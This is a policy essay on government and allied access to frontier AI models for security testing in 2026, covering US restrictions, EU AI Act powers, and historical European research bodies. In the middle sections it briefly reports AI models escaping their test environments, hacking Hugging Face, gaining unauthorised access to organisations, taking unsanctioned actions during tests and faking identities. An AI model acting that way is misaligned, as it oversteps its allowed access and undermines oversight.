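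American organisations got access back first. In a letter on 26 June, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick approved Mythos 5 for "certain trusted partners" (Fortune, 2026). The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned worldwide the next day. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), Mythos 5 came back only for a set of US organisations, while the company kept discussing international partners with the government. On 1 July the Commission confirmed that ENISA's invitation had not yet led to effective access (quoted in MLex, *EU to 'intensify' Anthropic discussions over Claude Mythos access*, 2026).

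The June ban is the best documented of the year's disputes because Anthropic published its account and Lutnick publicly confirmed the outcome. A parallel request to OpenAI is less certain because Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) relied on one unnamed source. It reported that two White House offices wanted GPT-5.6 to go only to government-approved partners at first.

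### From July to October

In mid-July CNBC reported that the administration was now choosing who could use both companies' restricted models. The report relied on two unnamed sources, according to Constantin (2026) in *The White House is now deciding who gets access to frontier AI*. A White House official denied this, saying that "decisions on timing and scope of releases rest entirely with the companies", according to Benzinga's *Trump Administration Seeks Control Over Who Gets OpenAI and Anthropic’s Most Powerful*. The two accounts can both be true, because a company that has just lost its main product for two weeks will probably feel pressure to comply with the next request, even if it has a legal right to refuse.

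UK AISI was running Mythos 5 by late July, according to the dates in Bot Mutiny's *Claude Mythos 5 Fake Identities in UK AISI Test* (2026). ENISA got the model in September, after what Techzine's *EU cybersecurity agency gains access to Mythos 5 after a 3-month delay* describes as months of wrangling over the nature and scope of access. The Commission confirmed on 10 September that ENISA was testing the model, which it may use only for defensive purposes. Neither the Commission nor Anthropic has said which configuration ENISA received, so it is unclear how much its tests could reveal.

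By then Anthropic had a newer version, Mythos 5.1, which it launched on 1 September for US organisations only. The Financial Times reported that UK AISI had not received it beforehand. The Next Web's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports* says this was the first time a developer had kept a major model from the institute before launch. The Financial Times relied on unnamed people, but Henry de Zoete, the institute's director, later acknowledged the lack of access. Anthropic did not explain its decision. Its system card for the 5.1 models does mention external tests by METR, which is American.

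A possible explanation emerged on 24 September, when Politico reported that the Office of the National Cyber Director, part of the White House, had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to hold new models back from UK AISI until the US government had tested them. Reuters' *White House Asks OpenAI, Anthropic To Hold Models From British Testers* (2026) describes Politico's sources as a person familiar with the matter and a senior administration official. A British official confirmed the report to Bloomberg the next day, so it is well supported, even though nobody has confirmed it on the record.

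The evidence for the reversal is weaker. On 11 October the Telegraph reported that the administration had dropped the request. According to The Straits Times, neither Trump's representatives nor the two companies immediately responded when Reuters asked about it. UK AISI has since tested GPT-6.2 Astra with its cyber safeguards off, which normally requires the developer's help, so the report is probably right at least about OpenAI. The interruption lasted longer than the 17 days between the two newspaper reports, because the institute had already missed Mythos 5.1 at the start of September. Anthropic now offers Mythos 5.2 to vetted organisations, but its product page, *Claude Mythos 5.2*, mentions neither UK AISI nor ENISA.

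The table shows how long each side waited after launch.

| Model | Launch in 2026 | UK AISI | EU agencies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview | 7 April | No wait; tested before launch | No confirmed access; reported offer to ENISA on 1 June |
| Mythos 5 | 9 June | Seven weeks at most | Three months (ENISA) |
| Mythos 5.1 | 1 September | Not available before launch; later access unconfirmed | No access as of 10 September |
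| GPT-6 Astra | 3 September | No wait; tested before launch | About a week (ENISA) |

ENISA waited five months for access to Mythos, counting from the first announcement, but about a week for GPT-6 Astra. Both waits were under the same US administration, so the developer evidently matters a great deal. Part of the difference is that the June order applied to Anthropic and not OpenAI. The companies still choose their testers most of the time, but the administration has shown that it can overrule them. The June order is the only binding restriction on foreign access in this record. The other interventions were objections or requests, and the companies seem to have largely complied.

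### Why the US government wants to test first

The senior official told Politico that the White House wanted to ensure US systems were secure before companies shared new models with partners. *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026) also quotes a blunter reason: "Because they're American companies".

The security argument is reasonable. A model that finds unknown flaws in common software will find them in the software that American agencies and power companies use. Whoever gets the model first can repair those flaws or exploit them, and every additional organisation with access is another place it could leak from. The 19 unsanctioned actions during UK AISI's own tests, 17 of them by Mythos 5, are a weak reason for singling out foreign testers, because models escaped from developers' test environments too.

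Even if the US government tests a model first, an ally can still test it before release if the Americans finish early enough. *OpenAI Has New AI Models. Here’s Why You Can’t Use Them* reports that an executive order of June 2026 planned a voluntary process in which companies would share models with the government 30 days before a wider release. If the American review took all 30 days and the company released the model immediately afterwards, UK AISI would have no time left to test it before release. Allies also could not plan around the process, because the White House finalised its testing framework in August but had not published it by 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*.

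Keegan McBride of the Tony Blair Institute gives a more political explanation. McBride thinks the US government increasingly treats its lead in AI as a security asset, so a British-led network of institutes that depends on early access could look like an attempt to govern American technology from abroad. If McBride is right, tighter security at UK AISI would not be enough to restore trust.

### Why allies want their own early tests

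An American review is meant to protect American systems. The German government wouldn't learn from it whether a model could break into a German bank. In May, when large American banks already had access, euro-area finance ministers pressed for it too, so that European banks and companies could check their own systems. Paul Timmers, a former Commission official, warned that European finance still relies on ageing software and that a failure at one institution could spread to others.

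The timing matters because other developers catch up. *Why we have six months to regulate the AI* (2026), from the Brussels think tank CEPS, estimates that open-weight models match the leading closed models after about six months. If so, ENISA's five-month wait used up most of the time defenders had before attackers could download an equivalent model. But six months is a rough guess. CEPS supports it partly with a 3.3% gap on a leaderboard that ranks models by users' preferences, which is a poor measure of hacking skill.

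In Washington, the most persuasive argument for allied testing is probably that it also helps Americans. Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher, says that UK AISI has more overall capacity than its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). If so, excluding UK AISI would remove some of the best scrutiny a model gets before Americans use it.

These arguments concern two kinds of access, which European politicians have often treated as the same. Banks and ENISA mainly need a working model to search their own systems for flaws before attackers have an equivalent. An evaluator like UK AISI needs to test a model before release, with its safeguards off. A government could get the first kind of access and still be unable to judge the model independently.

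### Closer ties or less dependence?

Grimm argues that AI security institutes should build long-term relationships with American developers and then use those relationships to get their governments access to frontier models. He is mainly concerned with AI for defence and public administration, where he thinks European models are too weak. He says that Mistral's Medium 3.5 performs worse than OpenAI's small GPT-5.4 nano and costs fourteen times as much. In his view, forcing governments to buy European models wouldn't close the gap, because even if three large governments together paid Mistral $3 billion a year, that would equal only 6% of Anthropic's annual revenue.

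For sensitive work, Grimm proposes that American companies run their models inside the allied country, on computers cut off from the internet, and update the models within a few weeks of each release. He compares this to Trident, the British nuclear programme, in which the UK controls its own weapons but needs the United States to maintain them.

Grimm wrote this about three days before the June ban, which tested the idea unusually quickly. Good relations with Anthropic did not protect anyone, because the order bound the company itself. UK AISI had the closest relationship of any foreign institute and still missed Mythos 5.1. The relationship did shorten the usual delay, though. The institute got Mythos Preview before launch and Mythos 5 at least six weeks before ENISA, and the interruption to its access seems to have been short.

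Grimm's proposal also lacks the agreement between two governments that Trident rests on, since his institutes would mostly deal with companies. A domestic copy of a model might keep running through a dispute, but without updates it would be out of date within about three months, as Anthropic launched new Mythos versions in April, June and September. Grimm accepts that the United States has become unreliable and that better mechanisms may exist. An agreement setting out when the US government must give allies access, and on what grounds it can suspend that access, would address the problem more directly.

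CEPS draws the opposite lesson. Writing five days after the ban, it complains that the EU is "queuing" for access and that the US can block that access overnight. It wants an AI Office that can evaluate hacking capabilities itself, without relying on what developers report. It also wants obligations for platforms that distribute open-weight models, such as GitHub and Hugging Face.

The events of June support this diagnosis, and it gained further support in September, when even the favoured British institute lost access. The remedy is only partial, because even a skilled in-house team could not test Mythos 5.1 unless Anthropic gave it access. Such a team would also take time to build. The AI Office began enforcing the EU's rules in August with 36 people, according to The Next Web's *EU cybersecurity agency is now testing Mythos 5 and GPT-6 Astra*.

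In-house expertise may still improve access indirectly. If Law is right that Anthropic preferred UK AISI for its track record, Anthropic would have found it harder to turn away a more capable AI Office. The two responses therefore overlap, because the expertise that CEPS wants would also make Grimm's relationships worthwhile for a developer. The Commission is already working with ENISA on a plan for structured access and intends to have a secure testing platform ready by the end of 2026. These steps could shorten negotiations over terms like those that held up ENISA, but they would not help if the company or the White House refused access.

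## Can law secure access that goodwill does not?

Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to demand access to frontier models, which it could previously only request. The European Union's AI Act, *Regulation (EU) 2024/1689* (2024), gives the Commission these powers, and its AI Office exercises them. They are broadest for general-purpose models with systemic risk. Such a risk comes from the capabilities of the most advanced models, can spread widely, and could significantly affect the EU market, public health, safety or fundamental rights. One example would be a model that helped amateurs shut down hospital computers across Europe.

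### From a letter to a recall

The Commission can put increasing pressure on a developer, and each measure has its own legal basis and conditions.

| What the Commission can do | Article | Main condition |
|---|---|---|
| Demand documents and information | 91 | It must state its purpose and set a deadline |
| Evaluate a model, with access to it | 92 | The information is not enough to judge compliance, or the Commission is investigating a systemic risk |
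| Appoint outside experts to evaluate it | 92 | The experts must be independent of developers |
| Require measures to reduce a risk | 93 | An evaluation has raised serious and substantiated concern about a systemic risk |
| Restrict, withdraw or recall a model | 93 | The step must be necessary and appropriate |
| Fine the developer | 101 | The developer acted intentionally or negligently |

Article 92 contains the most important power for independent testing. The Commission first consults the AI Board, which represents the member states, and may discuss with the developer its tests and safeguards. The Commission can then request access through an API, the channel software uses to query a model, or through "further appropriate technical means and tools", including source code.

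That phrase is vague, but the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), adopted in July, defines it broadly. Access can include the model's weights, the servers that host it, and anything the developer's own employees can use. The Commission can also make the developer switch off logs that would reveal what the testers were doing, so that the company could not learn the questions and train its next model to pass. But the access has to suit the purpose of the evaluation, so a developer could challenge a demand for weights if querying the model would answer the Commission's question.

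The Commission can appoint experts from its Scientific Panel, a group of 60 independent experts that began work in June, or find others through an open call. In judging their independence, it has to consider any contracts they have had with developers over at least the previous 12 months, though a recent contract does not automatically rule an expert out. This requirement is sensible but awkward, because the people with the most experience of frontier models usually got it by working with developers. METR, for instance, began a pilot with four developers in February.

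Article 101 of the EU AI Act caps fines at 3% of a developer's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A company with a turnover of $50 billion could be fined up to $1.5 billion. The Commission can fine a developer for refusing access or giving misleading answers, as well as for breaking the safety rules, so a developer can't avoid a fine simply by withholding evidence. Developers get at least 21 days to respond to preliminary findings.

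The Commission does not have to take these steps in order. Under Article 93, it needs an evaluation before it can require measures against a systemic risk, but the article sets no such condition for a withdrawal or recall. In an emergency, the Commission can keep a model off the market before it opens formal proceedings, if there is initial evidence of an infringement. A company that runs its model on its own servers could obey such an order quickly. A recall of an open-weight model would do little about the copies that people had already downloaded.

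### What the Code of Practice adds

The Commission does not intend to run every test itself. Article 55 of the Act obliges developers of models with systemic risk to evaluate them, and the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice explains how. Signing the code is voluntary, but a developer that doesn't sign has the same legal duties and must show the Commission that it meets them in some other way.

The European Commission's *Action Plan on Cybersecurity and Artificial Intelligence* (2026) summarises the code's rules on outside testing. Under Appendix 3.5, developers must use adequately qualified independent evaluators in addition to their own staff. Under Measure 7.4, they must give the AI Office any available reports from those evaluations along with the Model Report, which sets out the model's risks and safeguards. The AI Office can therefore read independent findings about models that AI Office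 staff have never tested.

The 2025 text of the code exempts a developer from using outside evaluators if its model is at least as safe as one that has already been through a full assessment, or if the developer has made a reasonable effort to find qualified evaluators and failed. The shortage of evaluators therefore weakens the rule. The Commission acknowledged in July that most leading organisations that evaluate models before release were based outside the EU. It plans to propose criteria for evaluators and to support a European evaluation capacity from 2027.

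### A model that Europeans cannot buy

The AI Act applies to developers anywhere in the world, but only if they place a general-purpose model on the EU market. If a developer supplies a model only to American organisations, as Anthropic did when it launched Mythos 5.1, the Commission has no right to test it, even if someone could use it to attack European companies. This gap is serious because developers are most likely to hold back the models that are best at hacking.

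Lawyers could disagree about what counts as a separate model. Fable 5 and Mythos 5 are two versions of one model with different safeguards, and Anthropic sold Fable 5 worldwide. Under the Commission's 2025 guidelines, a model remains the same model whatever its developer does to it after the main training run. On that reading, the Commission could demand access to the less restricted Mythos 5 when evaluating Fable 5. Anthropic could object that the Act regulates only what a company supplies in Europe. The guidelines would not bind a court that had to decide the question.

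The law is also unclear about some very small releases. A model reaches the market when a developer first supplies it for distribution or use in the EU in the course of a commercial activity, even free of charge. Supplying a model to a European bank that pays for access would almost certainly count. It is less clear whether giving ENISA free access for defensive testing, if that is the arrangement, would count. If it did, developers would have a new reason to refuse such requests, because agreeing to one would make the Act's other duties apply.

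### A model used only in-house

Developers also use models internally before releasing them, and may never release some. The Act's definition of a general-purpose model leaves out models used for research, development or prototyping before they reach the market. Its preamble, which courts use as a guide, also exempts a model used only for internal processes, as long as these are not essential to a product or service for others and do not affect people's rights. The Commission therefore can't demand to test a research model that has never left the laboratory, so Article 92, on its plainest reading, does not provide the pre-deployment access that UK AISI gets voluntarily.

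The law leaves more room for argument once the model goes on sale. Article 55 covers systemic risks that may stem from a model's development as well as its release and use, so the Commission could reasonably ask how the developer had contained the model during training and testing. By then, it would be too late to prevent anything that had gone wrong at that stage.

The escapes of summer 2026 have led to a real dispute over whether the EU's AI Act applies to models still being tested. An OpenAI agent broke out of its test environment and hacked Hugging Face, and an Anthropic model gained unauthorised access to three organisations. Barry Scannell, a partner at the law firm William Fry, told Euronews that the Act "very clearly doesn't apply" to development and testing. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026) also reports that an unnamed Commission official agreed the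 Commission would not enforce the Act during testing, but argued that it could once a model had escaped and affected the EU market. The Commission compares such an escape to a virus escaping from a laboratory.

Scannell's reading is closer to the wording. The exemption for testing does not cover tests in real-world conditions, but the Act defines those as trials of a system for its intended purpose, and a break-out hardly fits that definition. The Commission has a better argument available. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that unnamed people told Bloomberg in December that the incidents could count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research. This argument would be most convincing if the escaped model was a version of one that the company was already selling in Europe, because its duty to assess that model's risks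 would already have applied.

### When Washington forbids what Brussels demands

Suppose the Commission orders Anthropic to give it access to a model sold in Europe, but the US government forbids the company to share the model with foreigners, as it did in June. Articles 91 to 93 contain no exemption for a developer whose government forbids it to comply, so the Commission could fine the company or order it to withdraw the model. Neither would get the Commission access, because a company whose staff and offices are mostly in the United States will probably fear an American order more than a European fine. In June, a withdrawal would also have been pointless because Anthropic had already switched the models off for everyone.

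Lawyers would mostly argue about the fine. The Commission must show that the developer acted intentionally or negligently, and the fine must be proportionate. The developer would say that it had no lawful way to comply. The Commission could answer that the developer could have complied lawfully by no longer selling the model in Europe. The Commission has not yet fined anyone under these powers, so no court has had to choose between these arguments.

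The Commission might get around some American orders by using outside experts. The June order applied to foreign nationals, so American experts could in principle have tested the model for the Commission without leaving the United States. But the US government could respond by restricting what those experts reported to the Commission.

The Act is probably more useful against informal pressure. When the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic in September to withhold models from British testers, neither company could cite a legal duty to the British. If the request had concerned the AI Office and a model already on sale in Europe, they could have said that EU law required them to cooperate. But the September request was about unreleased models, for which that answer would be much weaker.

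### How the Commission has used its powers

In late August the Commission used its new powers for the first time, demanding information from leading developers about cybersecurity, safety and copyright, according to Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, did not name the companies. On 11 September, Commission spokesperson Thomas Regnier told developers to get their models under control and mentioned that the Commission could recall a model in extreme cases. Cornelißen (2026), in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*, notes that the Commission had not previously mentioned a recall publicly in connection with specific incidents.

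By 9 October the Commission had demanded information from OpenAI and Anthropic about the summer's attacks (dpa-AFX, *KI-Angriffe*, 2026). Both companies had already handed over documents voluntarily, but the AI Office considered them insufficient, according to a Euronews report cited in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026). This is a modest example of the law helping after goodwill had produced too little. Virkkunen said the requests covered security, external evaluation and how developers monitor the use of their models.

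The Commission later asked both companies for more detail on how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU, and what the companies had changed since. It also asked about reports that new frontier models are becoming harder to monitor (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*). In early December, Bloomberg reported that formal proceedings could open that month or in January. A Commission spokesperson said that it had "only sent requests for information" and was still assessing the replies.

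Four months after the powers took effect, the Commission had not publicly gone beyond Article 91 or tested its right of access to models. ENISA got access to Mythos 5 in September, but through negotiation. The possibility of a formal demand may have helped. But Anthropic had reportedly offered ENISA access to an earlier Mythos model in June, before the Commission could compel anything, so the timing is weak evidence that the law made the difference.

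Staffing is one constraint. Before the powers took effect, Virkkunen told a member of the European Parliament that the AI Office had more than 140 staff, over 40 of them in its AI safety unit. According to Pisonero Hernández, in *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office*, most of the unit have technical backgrounds, particularly in cybersecurity. The Next Web's figure of 36 may cover different people. By either figure, the unit is less than half the size of UK AISI's technical staff, and it also has legal and supervisory work. The Scientific Panel adds expertise, but most of its members work in academia.

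A small team limits what the Commission can do with its legal rights. A decision requesting access has to specify the technical means and conditions, so somebody in the AI Office must know what to ask for. A right to inspect a model's weights is also of little use without people who can interpret what they find. In a November open letter, which Uuk summarises, three European organisations asked EU leaders to address this, with support from two members of the European Parliament and researchers including Stuart Russell. The organisations point out that the most demanding duties depend on what developers declare about themselves. They ask the EU to build the capacity to check those claims, such as how much computing a developer has used and what its evaluations found. They also want the Commission to be ready to go as far as fines and removal from the market.

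### A Blueprint without duties

Article 92 covers the Commission's own evaluations. It does not give a Spanish hospital or a Polish power company the right to use a restricted model to look for flaws in its own systems. The Commission and ENISA want to help such organisations with a European Blueprint for structured access, which they announced in the July action plan.

The Blueprint should explain which organisations should qualify for access to models with advanced hacking capabilities, how to identify them and what security they need. It should also encourage developers to give early notice of restricted releases, and set out what the EU will do if a company or a foreign government cuts off access. The Commission published this plan a week after the US government lifted its June ban, which had been a case of such a cutoff.

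The Blueprint is guidance, so it will add no duties. The Commission can use it to explain existing law, but would need new legislation to make developers serve European hospitals. The Blueprint could still help a developer that wants to share a model but doesn't know whom to trust, since it would offer a common way to choose recipients. The code of practice already lists releasing a model in stages as a way to reduce risk, and the Blueprint could help decide who gets the model at each stage.

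The Commission promised the Blueprint for the last quarter of 2026. The AI Office updated the Act's Advisory Forum on the action plan on 16 November, but Uuk's account of that meeting mentions no finished Blueprint. The secure testing platform, also due that quarter, will not give access to organisations that lack it, because participants have to bring their own access keys.

### Does the power to compel cost trust?

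A regulator can compel a company to hand over documents and a working model, but it is much harder to compel an engineer to mention a strange result informally or suggest which test would be most revealing. This adds to the case for keeping a scientific institute separate from enforcement, as Germany intends to do with DE-AISI.

Most governments have avoided the problem by not giving their testers any powers. Schwab and colleagues found that almost every evaluation body in their sample of twenty jurisdictions lacked the power to act on its findings. Only 22% of the provisions they mapped were in binding law. Some governments probably made this choice because a body without powers is easier to set up and less likely to annoy a large company, rather than because they had carefully weighed trust against compulsion.

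The events of 2026 only partly support the argument for trust. UK AISI, which cannot compel anyone, usually got new models before the EU's agencies did, but it did not get Mythos 5.1 before launch. OpenAI shared its cybersecurity model with the AI Office in May, when everybody knew the office would be able to impose fines from August. UK AISI and the AI Office also differ in age, pay and track record, so comparing them can't isolate the effect of legal powers.

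The code of practice offers a compromise in which a developer works with an evaluator it is comfortable with and the AI Office receives the report. The regulator is not present during testing, but the developer still has some reason for caution because it knows from the start where the report will go. The developer may speak more frankly if it and the evaluator agree in advance which findings the report will include, but the AI Office would then learn less.

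### Should Britain legislate?

Britain has relied on developers' goodwill, although the governing Labour Party's 2024 election manifesto promised binding regulation of the handful of companies developing the most powerful models. In November 2024, Peter Kyle, then technology secretary, said that a planned bill would make the developers' voluntary testing agreements legally binding and turn the institute into an arm's-length body. In December 2025, more than 100 parliamentarians backed a call, organised by the campaign group ControlAI, for binding rules.

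The best argument for a statute is that Anthropic could withhold Mythos 5.1 from the institute without having to explain why. A British law could also go further than the AI Act by requiring access for a fixed period before release. This would give the institute a right to the kind of testing it does best.

Opponents can reasonably reply that the institute already gets most models early and that legal duties could make developers more guarded. Britain also has less leverage than the EU because its market is much smaller, so a developer could more easily delay launching there or not launch at all. If the White House already sees foreign testing as an attempt to govern American technology, requiring it by law could also provoke the kind of order that British law cannot override.

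The worry about leverage is the most serious of these, and it depends on how much the law requires. Requiring every developer to hand over model weights would invite a confrontation. A narrower statute could leave the voluntary agreements in place and let ministers require testing access only after a developer had refused it. Companies that already cooperate would notice little difference, and they could cite the law in response to an informal request like the one in September.

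## Why did some shared European research institutions succeed and others fail?

A country that cannot afford a testing team the size of Britain's could help pay for a shared one. European governments have jointly funded and governed research bodies since the 1950s, and supporters of a "CERN for AI" want them to do so again, as Juijn, Pataki and colleagues propose in *CERN for AI*. Of six earlier joint institutions, three became leaders in their fields, one spent a decade building rockets that never put a satellite into orbit, and two had mixed records.

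### Particles, molecules and weather

Twelve states founded CERN, the particle physics laboratory near Geneva, in 1954. Their physicists were leaving for the United States, and no single European country could afford the accelerators they needed. Under CERN's *Convention for the Establishment of a European Organization for Nuclear Research* (1953), each state pays in proportion to its average net national income over three years, and the council can cap any one state's share. For 2026, according to CERN, the 25 members owe a total of 1.23 billion Swiss francs. Germany pays 20.4% of this and Estonia 0.17%, but each has one vote. The budget needs two-thirds of the votes cast, so a large contributor cannot block it alone, though it can leave, as Spain did in 1969 before rejoining in 1983.

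The convention also limits what governments can ask of CERN by barring staff from taking instructions from them, ruling out military work, and requiring the laboratory to make its results public. CERN's first accelerator started up in 1957, eight years after the physicist Louis de Broglie proposed a European laboratory. The laboratory's best-known discovery, the Higgs boson, came in 2012.

Hoos and Irgens, two board members of a confederation of European AI laboratories, attribute CERN's success to six features:

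- a treaty
- independence from industry and from individual governments
- a council with both scientific and political delegates
- stable public money
- concentration in one place
- scientists who come for a time and then take what they have learned home

Hoos and Irgens are campaigning for an AI equivalent of CERN, so they have a reason to describe it as a blueprint. But most of their list matches CERN's convention.

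CERN kept a single site partly by luck. In the 1960s it planned a much larger accelerator at a second laboratory, and several countries competed to host it. The dispute ended only after John Adams, who was to lead the project, proposed in 1970 to build the machine next to the existing laboratory. CERN's convention still provides for more than one laboratory, each with its own director-general.

In 1962 leading scientists met at CERN to discuss an international laboratory for molecular biology, but the European Molecular Biology Laboratory (EMBL) did not open until 1974, with ten member states. The case for pooling resources was weaker than in physics, because a national laboratory could afford most of the equipment. EMBL also offered its members trained people. Most of its scientists can stay for no more than nine years before they must find a job elsewhere. EMBL's *Alumni Impact Report 2017*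 (2017) lists "continuous staff turnover" among the organisation's principles.

A small member state can benefit from EMBL without hosting a building or receiving a quota of contracts if enough scientists return home, which depends on why researchers move. The drawback is that EMBL regularly loses experienced people. Such losses would hurt an AI testing team more than a biology laboratory, because much of the team's value lies in staff who have seen many models and can recognise a strange result.

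EMBL's members kept some control over its direction. Its founding agreement requires two-thirds of all members to approve the staff rules and a unanimous vote to change the laboratory's programme (Slov-Lex, 2018). EMBL has still grown, reaching 29 member states by its fiftieth anniversary (EMBL, 2024). Christiane Nüsslein-Volhard and Eric Wieschaus did their Nobel-winning work on the genes that shape fruit-fly embryos there in its first years.

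The European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF) has a narrower task. In the late 1960s, national weather services could forecast a few days ahead. Forecasting further ahead required a bigger computer and a better model of the whole atmosphere than most of them could pay for. European governments began discussing a joint centre in 1967, its convention came into force in 1975, and it issued its first operational forecasts from Reading, England, in 1979. Members pay according to national income, as at CERN. They keep their own weather services, which use the centre's output every day.

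Anyone can check whether the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF) is doing its job. Forecasters compare a prediction for, say, air pressure over Europe in six days' time with what then happens, and centres around the world exchange scores calculated in the same way. ECMWF has usually scored better than its American counterpart. In October 2012 its forecasts showed Hurricane Sandy turning towards the American coast days before the main US model did, and Congress then paid for more computing at the US weather service. AI evaluators have no score like this, because nobody may ever learn whether a model that passed its safety tests was dangerous.

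### A rocket in national pieces

By early 1960 Britain had spent about £60 million on the Blue Streak ballistic missile and concluded that it was too vulnerable to use as a weapon. Harold Macmillan's government wanted to save the investment and show goodwill towards the European Economic Community, which it hoped to join, so it offered Blue Streak as the first stage of a European satellite launcher. France would build the second stage, Germany the third and Italy a test satellite, while Belgium and the Netherlands supplied ground equipment and Australia the launch site. The resulting European Launcher Development Organisation (ELDO) came into being in 1964.

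Each government placed the contracts for its own part. Britain had expected to pay a quarter of the cost but ended up with 38.79%, because it needed partners and kept making concessions to get them (Krige and Russo, 2000, *A History of the European Space Agency*). Many experts opposed the plan. In December 1961, Edoardo Amaldi, one of CERN's founders, warned about the difficulty of matching three rocket stages and a satellite from four countries (quoted in Krige and Russo, 1994, *Reflections on Europe in Space*).

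Amaldi was right. Two test flights failed in 1967 because of faults in the French stage. The original cost estimate for the programme was £70 million, then worth $196 million. In 1966 ministers set a ceiling equivalent to $626 million, and two years later a working group expected the programme to cost between $710 million and $770 million. Britain refused to pay for anything above the ceiling. In November 1971 the guidance computer and other systems on the first Europa II, an upgraded version of the rocket, failed 130 seconds into its flight. The rocket went off course and broke up 20 seconds later.

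General Robert Aubinière, who led the inquiry, mainly blamed the management. ELDO's central staff had little authority over the companies, because the founding states had insisted that national agencies deal with their own industries. In the third stage, one firm had wired the upper section and another the lower. The connection between them broke basic rules about separating signals from power supplies, and nobody had taken responsibility for the whole. Both firms were German, so dividing the rocket between nations was only one cause of the confusion, and a single country could make the same mistake if nobody was in charge of fitting the parts together.

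Aubinière thought the rocket could still fly if ELDO got real technical authority and $21–27 million more, but governments had lost patience and ended the programme in April 1973. In his 1994 essay on ELDO, John Krige reasonably cautions against calling the organisation a complete failure, since French engineers used what they had learned there in their next rocket, though those lessons were expensive.

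A sister organisation, the European Space Research Organisation (ESRO), did better over the same years with many of the same members. It built scientific satellites, supervised their assembly itself and launched them on American rockets. After a difficult start, it got three into orbit in 1968. European governments could evidently cooperate in space when somebody had overall control of the product.

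### Symphonie and the American launch conditions

NASA attached conditions to ESRO's use of American rockets. During negotiations in 1966, it insisted on unrestricted access to the data from any satellite it launched, even when Europe had paid for the launch. European scientists objected, but they had no other rocket. NASA's only concession was to give the scientists privileged use of their data for a year.

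The better-known case is Symphonie, an experimental communications satellite that France and Germany agreed to build in 1967. They had hoped to launch it on Europa II, but after ELDO's failures they needed an American rocket. In September 1972 NASA confirmed that it would launch Symphonie without further conditions if the satellite was purely experimental. If the owners wanted the option of commercial use, they would need clearance under the rules of Intelsat, the American-led organisation that ran international satellite communications. In practice, the United States would launch a commercial regional system if either it or two-thirds of Intelsat's members supported the system. French and German negotiators went to Washington early in 1973 but could not get these terms relaxed. The two satellites flew from Florida in December 1974 and August 1975, and Inventing Europe's *The unfinished Symphonie*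 says the contract allowed only experimental and humanitarian uses.

On 31 July 1973, European ministers approved the French-led rocket that became Ariane. *The genesis of Ariane 1*, published by the manufacturer ArianeGroup, presents the American terms for launching Symphonie, a Franco-German satellite, as the reason for this decision. That explanation is a little too simple. French governments had wanted an independent launcher since the 1960s, and the French space agency, CNES, published its design in the same month that NASA confirmed its terms. Germany owned half of Symphonie and faced the same terms, yet preferred to work with NASA on a laboratory for the Space Shuttle. Krige and Russo's official history seems more accurate in giving the terms a smaller role, as a crucial argument for people in Paris who already wanted the rocket.

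American offers of partnership also proved unreliable. NASA had invited Europe to help build the Shuttle and related vehicles, including a space tug to move satellites between orbits. In June 1972 a European delegation arrived for talks and, according to the history, was amazed to learn that NASA had withdrawn the tug and reduced the other work on offer.

Ministers got Ariane approved by trading projects. France took the rocket and most of its cost, Germany took the Shuttle laboratory, and Britain took a maritime communications satellite. Each also paid a small part of the cost of the others' projects. Germany paid about 18.5% of Ariane's cost and Britain 1.8%. CNES had executive responsibility for Ariane, and a French prime contractor was to choose the foreign suppliers. Ariane first flew in December 1979. According to a first-hand account in Via Satellite, it had already won an order from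 Intelsat, the organisation whose interests the American conditions had protected.

Independent access to space took money as well as time. In 1968 governments agreed to prefer a European launcher if it cost at most 125% as much as an American one, but the European rockets then being built cost more than twice as much. Europe also had to maintain its independence. In 2024 the European Union had to launch navigation satellites on SpaceX rockets because Ariane 5 had retired and its successor was late. CSIS's *Strategic Ambition vs Structural Dependency* describes Europe as still dependent on American space capabilities and vulnerable to changes in US foreign policy.

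For AI testing, the Symphonie case supports accepting restricted access to American models while building an alternative. France and Germany launched their Symphonie satellites under American terms while they worked on Ariane. But Ariane could carry the same satellite as an American rocket, whereas a European frontier model could not replace access to the American ones. The closest equivalent to Ariane would be a European team and testing platform good enough that developers wanted to use them, though the US government could still withhold the models.

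### What fair return costs

ESRO and parts of ELDO's work merged into the European Space Agency (ESA) in 1975. ESA inherited a rule called fair return, or *juste retour*, under which a member state gets contracts in proportion to what it pays. Officials measure this with a return coefficient, which is a country's share of the contracts, by value, divided by its share of the budget. A coefficient of 1 means the two shares are equal.

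Without such a rule, the money had gone to the countries with the strongest companies. From 1963 to October 1966, France paid 19.1% of ESRO's budget and its firms won 38.9% of the contracts, with routine work counted at a quarter of its value. Its coefficient, the share of contracts divided by the share of the budget, was therefore about 2.

| Country | Share of budget | Share of contracts | Return coefficient |
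|---|---|---|---|
| France | 19.10% | 38.90% | 2.03 |
| Switzerland | 3.43% | 6.50% | 1.90 |
| Italy | 11.70% | 8.90% | 0.76 |
| United Kingdom | 25.00% | 15.09% | 0.60 |
| Germany | 22.60% | 12.30% | 0.54 |
| Denmark | 2.21% | 0.68% | 0.31 |

Spain threatened to leave the European Space Research Organisation (ESRO) in 1968, and Denmark did the same in 1970. Italy refused to pay for a pair of satellites that had gone far over budget and gave Italian firms little work. ESRO responded by encouraging companies to form consortia across borders. If two bids were roughly equal, it chose the one that brought countries' shares of contracts closer to their shares of funding. Italy's refusal also set a precedent for optional programmes, in which a state pays only for the projects it wants. ESRO's successor, the European Space Agency, kept both practices and made only its science programme and basic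 costs compulsory.

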